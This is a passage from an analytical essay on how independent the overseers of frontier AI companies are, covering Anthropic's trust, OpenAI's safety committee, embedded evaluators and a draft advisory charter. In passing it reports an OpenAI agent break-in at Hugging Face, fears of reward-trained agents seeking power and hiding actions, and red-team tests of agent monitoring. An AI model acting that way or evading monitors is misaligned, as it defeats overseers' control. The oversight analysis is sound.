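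This protects the trust from investors much better than from the people it helps to supervise. To remove the trust's powers, a founder would need most of the staff to agree, and employees who joined Anthropic for its mission might refuse. But these employees also work for the founders and own shares that would lose value if the trust's directors held back a profitable model.

Some override may be justified, because five people who choose their own successors and answer to nobody could become as entrenched as judges with life tenure, without a judge's duty to explain decisions in public. Publishing the full terms would let outsiders assess whether the override is hard enough to use.

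### Financial disinterest as a condition of office

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. Quartz (2026) reports that trustees hold no equity and that Anthropic pays them only for their time and service. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, a stake of one ten-thousandth would have been worth $150 million, enough to make almost anyone reluctant to elect directors who might halt a release.

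A bar on equity doesn't stop a trustee from later taking a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company beforehand. But the remaining trustees now know that a seat on the trust can lead to an executive post at Anthropic, which is worth far more than a trustee's fee. German constitutional judges may also need another job when their terms end, but they don't usually go to work for the government they have just been judging.

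The bar also concerns personal stakes, but trustees' employers could still receive money. Shah runs a global health charity and Fontaine runs a think tank. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which will donate to philanthropic organisations. A grant to a trustee's employer would give the trustee no equity, but it would still be a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Trustees should at least disclose if their organisations might apply for a grant.

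Anthropic describes financial disinterest as a condition for trustees but not for the directors they elect, and the directors are the ones who can block the company's decisions.

### How OpenAI's Foundation, company and committee fit together

Outsiders with legal power have a more direct role in safety decisions at OpenAI than at Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee governs safety and security practices in both organisations. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

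OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, among its members, so he was helping to oversee his own management. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee that could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved.

The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI completed a restructuring. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit based in California, so it needed the attorneys general of both states not to oppose the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection that listed OpenAI's undertakings, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a similar memorandum with the company.

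Under these undertakings, the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can remove them. The committee stays with the Foundation and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The power to go beyond the thresholds is valuable because OpenAI writes them. A committee that could only enforce them could not stop a release that a lax threshold allowed.

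The undertakings also require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh profit against other interests, as Anthropic's do.

The committee's chair cannot be a director of the Group, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who were not on the Group's board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

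Two separate directors are not many when Bret Taylor chairs both boards and the undertakings allow most other Foundation directors to sit on both. If the committee halted an important product, a Foundation board made up largely of the Group's directors could choose the committee's next members.

The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI. It owned about 26% of the Group when the restructuring took effect, and this stake funds its charitable work. Halting a release could therefore leave the Foundation with less money for medical research or community grants, which its directors might sincerely regard as harm to the public. The trustees of Anthropic's trust don't face this dilemma because the trust's share is worth nothing.

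OpenAI has the advantage that someone outside the company can enforce its promises. Axon's advisors had operating principles but nobody to enforce them, whereas an attorney general can take a charity to court. But Credit Suisse's regulator chose not to act, and an attorney general may do the same.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He observes board meetings at OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, but has no vote there, so he counts towards the minimum of two Foundation directors who do not sit on the Group's board.

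Christiano kept part of his government work. He is a senior technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that evaluates frontier models, and he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal addresses the obvious conflict but deprives the agency of an expert on its central task. In 2024 he had separated his roles more completely, leaving Anthropic's trust, where he was one of the first trustees, to join the agency's predecessor.

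In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he thought the job was urgent. He believed AI might soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress enough to produce systems far more capable than people. Companies currently train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, and he feared this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these figures were subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

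He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

Christiano also tried to stop OpenAI from using his reputation. He wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of its safety practices, and that people should judge all AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify from outside. Few advisors in earlier cases took such care when they accepted. His statement shows that a new director can publicly doubt the company's direction, although publishing a general warning on arrival is much easier than revealing a particular dispute later.

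### November 2023: formal power under pressure

In 2023, as now, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could outvote or remove them. Their legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission.

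On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the decisions just before the public did.

By Monday, Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

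No court overturned Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed it for the new board and concluded that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required them to remove him. The old directors lost because other people controlled what OpenAI needed to function. The staff knew how to build its models and could take that knowledge elsewhere. Microsoft supplied the computing power, held a licence to much of the technology and had jobs ready for the staff. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Employees who signed the letter may have done so from loyalty, but they also had a financial interest in signing.

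The directors weakened their position by giving the staff almost no explanation and by choosing Mira Murati as interim chief executive, who soon joined the calls for Altman's return. They might have kept more people on their side if they had published their evidence and found an acceptable successor beforehand. But they would still have faced employees with a great deal of money at stake and a rival employer willing to hire all of them.

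Altman compromised by staying off the board until March 2024 and accepting the outside review. But three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats, which is a clear warning to anyone who might use the same power again.

Dismissing a popular chief executive is about the hardest formal power to use, because every employee has to choose a side. Employees have much less at stake when a single model is held back, since most would keep their jobs, colleagues and shares, and some would probably agree with the decision. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release is therefore easier to use than the old board's power to fire Altman, even though it is legally smaller. Anthropic's trustees are worse placed, because their strongest move is to replace directors. If they did so to stop a release that the founders wanted, the result might look a lot like OpenAI in 2023,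 except that founders and staff would have a formal way to overrule the trustees.

### Six questions for two bodies

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks? | Sitting trustees, after notice to a board committee that includes Anthropic's president | The Foundation's board |
| Who pays? | Anthropic's arrangements limit pay to time and service, with no equity | Not stated in the announcement of Christiano's appointment |
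| Who can remove? | Fellow trustees can decline to renew a one-year term; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | The Foundation's board, which must tell the attorneys general about significant governance changes |
| What can they see? | Advance notice of certain major actions, under the charter before the listing; otherwise mainly what directors and staff share | The chair attends the Group's board meetings and gets its directors' information |
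| Who may speak publicly? | The trust contributes a commentary to Anthropic's annual public benefit report; no published right for individual trustees | No published right to disclose a dispute |
| Must the company answer? | No published duty to answer advice, but the trust can replace directors | The company must comply if the committee halts a release |

The commentary comes at the end of a report that Anthropic (2026) writes about its own progress. It gives the trustees a regular chance to address the public, and they could use it to disagree with the company's account.

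### Are directors better checks than advisors?

Supporters of putting outsiders on the board can cite directors' legal duties and powers. A director must act in good faith and put the organisation's interests first, and stockholders or an attorney general may sue one who doesn't. A Delaware director who needs the company's records to do the job can ask a court to order the company to provide them. OpenAI's Expert Council had no comparable right and had to rely on briefings. Directors also vote, so managers need their support before acting, whereas they can proceed without an advisor's agreement.

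These rights are less useful when directors don't know what to ask for. Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The directors could have demanded almost any document about the product, but they first had to know it was coming. Meta's Oversight Board, which had far weaker rights, had the same problem with cross-check.

Legal duties can also draw directors towards the company. A director owes it loyalty and must usually keep boardroom information confidential, so a director who loses a vote can't publish the evidence. AGMAI's mathematicians owe OpenAI no such loyalty. Shortly before the dismissal, Altman complained to Toner about an academic paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, because he thought criticism from a board member was particularly harmful to the company.

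How much weight directors must give to profit depends on the wording of their duty. Anthropic's directors must balance profit with the public interest, which leaves them room to decide either way. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue them for getting the balance wrong, so someone harmed by an Anthropic model could not. OpenAI's undertaking is stricter because it excludes profit from safety decisions and makes public officials responsible for enforcement. OpenAI therefore has the clearer rule about what its overseers may consider, although Anthropic's overseers are more disinterested.

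A director with a vote and early information is better placed to stop a dangerous release than an advisor with neither, but the advisor is usually freer to warn the public that a release was a mistake. A member of the Safety and Security Committee who lost an argument about a model would probably have to stay silent or resign. Axon's advisors faced the same choice in 2022, but the committee member would probably have more confidential information.

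## Who picks and pays outside evaluators

Directors and advisors get most of their facts about a company's models from the company's own staff. Outside evaluators can test the models and inspect the company's safety measures themselves, and so supply facts that the company did not produce. But the company usually chooses the evaluator and may also pay the fee, which gives the evaluator a reason to report what the company wants to hear. Economists have tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the evaluator, though they studied factories rather than AI companies.

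### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

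The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool. The fee was fixed in advance and high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Separate teams re-measured pollution at a random selection of plants, so an auditor who invented a reading might get caught. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

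Auditors in the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the re-measurements showed that 59% did. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant actually emitted. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully on plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

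The plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the normal spread in readings. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

Because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system, this is better evidence about paying for independence than any comparison of existing panels or agencies. It doesn't show which part of the system worked, because every plant in the treated group got the random assignment of auditors, the central payment, the fixed fee and the re-checks together. Central payment might achieve little without re-checks, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could skip the visit and make up the numbers. Re-checks alone might have been enough, if auditors still paid by the plants had feared being caught. The accuracy bonus was added a year later, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that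 the re-checks were real, so the timing doesn't isolate the bonus's effect either.

An AI company that stopped paying its evaluators would therefore copy only one part of what worked in Gujarat. It would still choose them, and probably nobody would repeat their tests. Repeating those tests is also harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model is deceptive. In Gujarat, the reports also went to a regulator who read them and had the power to punish the plants. More truthful reports about AI models might change a company's behaviour less if nobody with similar power received them.

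### Fees that companies cannot withhold

The United States pays for part of its financial oversight with a compulsory levy. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The act also gave secure funding to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body that writes American accounting rules. FASB had previously relied partly on voluntary contributions from the companies and accountants who had to follow those rules.

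Listed companies now pay both bodies an annual fee based mainly on market value. A company that dislikes an inspection or a new accounting rule can't reduce its fee in response. It can't easily refuse to pay either, because PCAOB rules generally forbid an audit firm to give a clean opinion on a company's accounts while its fee is overdue.

Congress used the levy to fund re-checks of audits, but a listed company still hires and pays its own auditor, through a committee of independent directors. The Gujarat experiment changed both how auditors were paid and how their work was re-checked.

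A levy protects the overseers from companies but not from politicians. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget each year. The original law let the SEC remove members only for cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the proposal. In 2009, members of Congress threatened to step in if FASB did not relax its rules on how banks value their assets, and FASB relaxed them within weeks, even though its income was safe throughout.

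Another weakness of a levy on frontier AI companies is that a handful of them would each pay a large share of the budget, and they could easily lobby together to lower the levy. The accounting bodies depend less on any one company because thousands of listed companies share their cost.

### Evaluators that refuse the companies' money

No such levy funds the evaluators of frontier AI. One of the best known, METR, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Most of its income is donations from foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from advising the European Commission's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*.

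METR also rejects donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if the donor was not a senior decision-maker and company employees provided less than half of its funding. But an organisation that lost half its income over one report might have to close. The stricter rule is becoming more expensive to keep, because share sales have made many AI company employees rich and some of them want to donate to AI safety.

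METR accepts what it calls a "significant" amount of free use of the companies' models, for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. A company that wanted to punish METR could start charging for this, though METR could probably now afford to pay. But METR could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

Companies have also had power over what METR publishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review of its safety claims or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording and clarified some points without altering its conclusions. Readers can therefore have some confidence in the review, but less than if there had been no veto, because reviewers who know about a veto may leave out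 the passage most likely to provoke it. The review also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. METR expected different terms for its later work.

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, so it doesn't depend on companies or donors for its budget. But ministers can cut that budget, and they have aims besides safety. In 2025 the government signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, partly to attract investment. The institute also helps fund METR, so the two are not entirely separate sources of scrutiny.

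On access, the British institute's position is much closer to METR's. The government set it up in 2023 without the legal power to demand a company's unreleased models. Public funding means the institute doesn't need fees from companies, but it has still relied on them agreeing to share those models.

### Dependence through access

A company can shut out an unpaid evaluator without announcing it, by declining the evaluator's next request, granting it only two days before release, or inviting a different evaluator instead. If donors support the evaluator because of its inside access, it could then lose donations as well as information.

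In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

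Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank supervisor. A bank supervisor works for a government, but Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it would be examining. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw under the rules that apply to accountants.

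The point about authority is correct, and METR has never claimed otherwise. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, said that METR did not mean to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. The point about closeness is harder to judge. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them know one another, a tie that refusing company money doesn't remove. A rule as strict as the ones accountants follow might leave almost nobody to do the work.

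METR's published work is some evidence that fear of losing access has not silenced it. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. In November 2026 METR assessed how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, and the report alarmed others in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies kept working with METR. However, this record includes only what METR was able to publish.

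### The dismissals at OpenAI

Altman matched Amodei's commitment on 12 September, promising that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI had already asked METR to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that summer.

Less than three weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's side of the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

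OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company later described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. But Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job", said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR.

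On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal and advisory groups. They denied going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on, so Korbak had followed the rules as they then stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. They wrote that he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

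Wang's case did not involve evaluators. OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking information to a news site that had reported on a new OpenAI model whose reasoning might be harder to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo being shared. They wrote that nobody at OpenAI had raised the matter with them, so they had had no chance to answer.

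OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It called the researchers' conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which relays CNBC's report.

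Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has published neither the policies nor the evidence. The company has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality, and evaluators partly share it, since no company will give outsiders access to its systems if it expects secrets to leak. But the two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear when the three acted, and OpenAI could help settle that by publishing the rules with their dates.

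Whatever the reason, the dismissals exposed a gap in evaluators' independence. METR takes no money from OpenAI, so OpenAI can't cut its funding. But METR's investigators needed an OpenAI employee to explain the systems and find the records, and OpenAI could dismiss that employee at any time. Other staff now have a reason to tell evaluators as little as they can. The three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help honest employees on both sides of the argument, including those who want to protect OpenAI's secrets.

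They also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much narrower access than Altman had promised.

### What evaluators could see by December

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also set the condition that, to be independent, Anthropic's evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

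OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
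| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, starting in early December |

Three of the four look like independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, although he approves of OpenAI getting the help. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire does not do everything OpenAI wants.

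Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

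Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious worry is unlikely to share it under those terms, especially a few weeks after the dismissals.

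OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. She may well be right. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. But by early December OpenAI had not given any of the four the access that Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments under a White House accord but not Altman's pledge. The concern in the letter that OpenAI would drop METR proved wrong, but the concern about narrower access was largely right.

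Apollo's publication rules with OpenAI are better than the ones METR accepted from Anthropic for its August report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an "essential part" of the pilot. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

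Transluce has editorial control of its report but is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because a company may use its most capable models on its own work long before it sells them. METR has argued since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so at least one body outside OpenAI's management will see the unpublished results.

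## Which protections would work at a frontier AI company

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release because of Transluce's findings, but its members have no published right to tell outsiders about a dispute. Other bodies lack different protections.

| Body | Who picks? | Who pays? | Who can remove? | What can they see? | Who may speak publicly? | Must the other side answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
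| US federal judges | President and Senate | Congress, which cannot cut pay | Congress, by impeachment | Evidence in the case | Judges, including dissenters | Yes, rulings bind |
| National Academies committee | The Academies | The sponsor, through the Academies | Disbands after its report | Evidence it gathers | The Academies publish the report | No |
| US vaccine committee | Health secretary | Government | Health secretary, at will | Evidence presented at open meetings | Members vote in public | No general duty |
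| UN AI panel | General Assembly | UN and donors | No stated procedure | No power to demand information | The panel | No |
| EU AI panel | Commission | Commission, per task | Commission, on listed grounds | Company documents, if the AI Office agrees | Commission publishes, with exceptions | Partly, within two weeks |
| DeepMind Health reviewers | DeepMind | DeepMind | No published rule | Contracts and data centre | All members | No, but it did |
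| Google's ATEAC | Google | Unpaid | No published rule | What Google showed them | Members, in general terms | No |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board | Axon, later with members | Axon | No published rule | Products in development | Members, once a product was public | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board and Meta | A trust that Meta funds | Trustees, for failing in duties | Mostly what Meta discloses | The board | Yes, within 60 days |
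| OpenAI's Expert Council | OpenAI | Not published | No published rule | Briefings | No published right | No |
| OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission | OpenAI | Not published | Temporary body | Senior researchers | OpenAI posted its report | No |
| AGMAI | Its members | Unpaid | Its members | What OpenAI shares | Members, except on secrets | No |
| Anthropic's trust | Sitting trustees | Anthropic, without equity | Fellow trustees; founders and staff can overrule the trust | Mostly what directors and staff share | Trustees, in an annual commentary | It elects directors |
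| OpenAI's safety committee | Foundation board | Not published | Foundation board | What the company's directors see | No published right | Yes, if it halts a release |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited it | Mostly donors | Anthropic can end its access | Employee-like access | METR, after some redactions | No |

Every company chose at least some of the first members of the bodies it set up, and only Meta accepted a written duty to respond to advice. The groups differ most in how freely their members can speak publicly. DeepMind's reviewers and AGMAI's mathematicians could speak most freely but had no power over the company. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's committee members have the most power and the least freedom to object publicly as individuals.

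Google closed both of its panels, Axon bypassed its board, Meta cut its board's budget, and OpenAI kept working on adult mode after its council objected. No company in these cases openly dismissed an individual advisor for giving unwelcome advice. Much of a charter therefore has to cover closure, funding and consulting the advisors in time. It should also protect individual members, since a company that can't use the other methods may try dismissal.

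### What carries over

Five conditions make a frontier AI company harder to advise than a government or a court. Advisors need to see trade secrets and findings that could help an attacker. Companies decide on releases within weeks, few experts lack ties to the industry, and expert knowledge goes out of date quickly. A company can also abandon any commitment it made voluntarily.

| Protection | Verdict | Reason |
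|---|---|---|
| An outside institution picks members | Carries over | Choosing people requires no access to company secrets |
| Removal only for listed causes | Carries over | A company can promise this by contract without slowing its work |
| Life tenure | Does not carry over | Knowledge of AI can date within a year or two |
| A single fixed term | Carries over if changed | Nine or twelve years is too long for technical experts |
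| A ban on financial ties | Carries over if changed | A ban that included all past ties would leave too few experts |
| Unpaid service | Does not carry over | Regular work inside a company takes too much time |
| Money in an irrevocable trust | Carries over if changed | The trust must always hold several years' costs |
| A levy on several companies | Carries over if changed | Companies can leave unless a law or a long contract holds them in |
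| Re-checks of evaluators' results | Carries over if changed | There is no agreed test for deception, so evaluators must compare several methods |
| Secret votes | Does not carry over | Managers usually hear the advisors' views directly |
| Public dissent | Carries over if changed | Someone outside the company must rule quickly on what is secret |
| A reply within 60 days | Carries over if changed | The company could release the model before replying |

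### A draft charter

Suppose a company wants nine part-time advisors on the safety of its models and budgets $2 million a year for their work. Paying each advisor $100,000 would cost $900,000 and leave $1.1 million for staff and outside experts. The advisors' charter should be a contract with a host institution, such as a university or scientific academy, rather than an internal policy.

> 1\. This agreement binds the company, its successors and any affiliate that develops its models. The host institution or any member may enforce it in court.

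The clause mentions affiliates because DeepMind's health panel closed when the team it reviewed moved elsewhere in the same corporate group. A frontier AI company's panel should cover large training runs, internal use of unreleased models, public releases and changes to the company's safety policy. Members should also be free to raise subjects they haven't been asked about, as AGMAI did.

> 2\. The host institution invites nominations, publishes its criteria and chooses the members. No member may work for a frontier AI company, hold shares in one or be discussing a job with one.

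AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, complains that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and is then offered a much better job there while evaluating it. Checks on financial ties should therefore include close relatives' shares.

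A stricter rule would be hard to apply because experts are scarce. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how often evaluators share funders and board members, and how many have worked in the industry. The head of Guidelight, an AI standards group, for example, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor. Banning everyone with such a history would exclude many of the people who understand the companies best. A more practical rule would require members to disclose ties from the previous five years and bar them from working for the company for two years after they leave. Only about four of the nine members need to be experts in frontier models. The others could come from fields such as computer security, public health or law, where it is easier to find people with no ties.

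The host institution could itself become a weak point, since AI companies give universities grants and computing power. It should publish everything it receives from the company.

### Terms of office

> 3\. Each member serves one term of six years. One seat and two seats fall vacant in alternate years.

With six-year terms, if the company gained control of appointments, it would have a majority of five of the nine members in the third or fourth year. The first nine members would need terms of one to six years. They should draw lots for these, because otherwise whoever assigned the terms could give the longest ones to the friendliest members. Nine-year terms, with one vacancy a year, would delay the company's majority until the fifth year.

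Shorter terms keep members' knowledge more current but weaken this protection. The table assumes that there are nine members, that none can serve again, and that vacancies are spread as evenly as possible.

| Length of term | Seats vacant each year | Yearly rounds needed to replace a majority | New members needed per decade | Average time since appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 1 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 years |
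| 6 years | 1 and 2 alternately | 3 or 4 | 15 | 3 years |
| 3 years | 3 | 2 | 30 | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 9 | 1 | 90 | 6 months |

With three-year terms, new management could replace a majority of the advisors in its second year. The host would also have to find 30 suitable people every decade, and that many may not exist.

Six years is a reasonable compromise. Technical members would still fall behind, so the panel should use part of its budget to hire current specialists for particular questions, much as DeepMind's reviewers hired a security firm. Bak-Coleman also worries that evaluators will go easy on a company to get invited back. Hiring through the panel helps with this because the company would not choose the specialists.

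Staggered terms protect the panel from whoever appoints its members, but they don't prevent seats from being left empty. Anthropic's trust went without its majority for months because seats went unfilled. If the host leaves a seat empty for 90 days, the remaining members should fill it.

> 4\. Only the host institution may remove a member, and only for serious misconduct, a hidden conflict of interest or missing four meetings in a row. It may never remove a member for their advice.

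The attendance test replaces "incapacity", which is too open to interpretation. Deliberately publishing a genuine secret would count as misconduct, because otherwise no company would show the panel anything valuable.

### Money

An endowment that spends 4% of its value a year has to be 25 times the annual budget. The panel, at $2 million a year, would need an endowment of $50 million. A board on the scale of Meta's, at $30 million a year, would need $750 million.

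The larger sum is only 0.05% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation before its listing, so the biggest companies could afford it. By the same arithmetic, the $280 million that Meta announced for its Oversight Board in 2019 and 2022 would have supported $11.2 million a year only if the board had received all of it at once.

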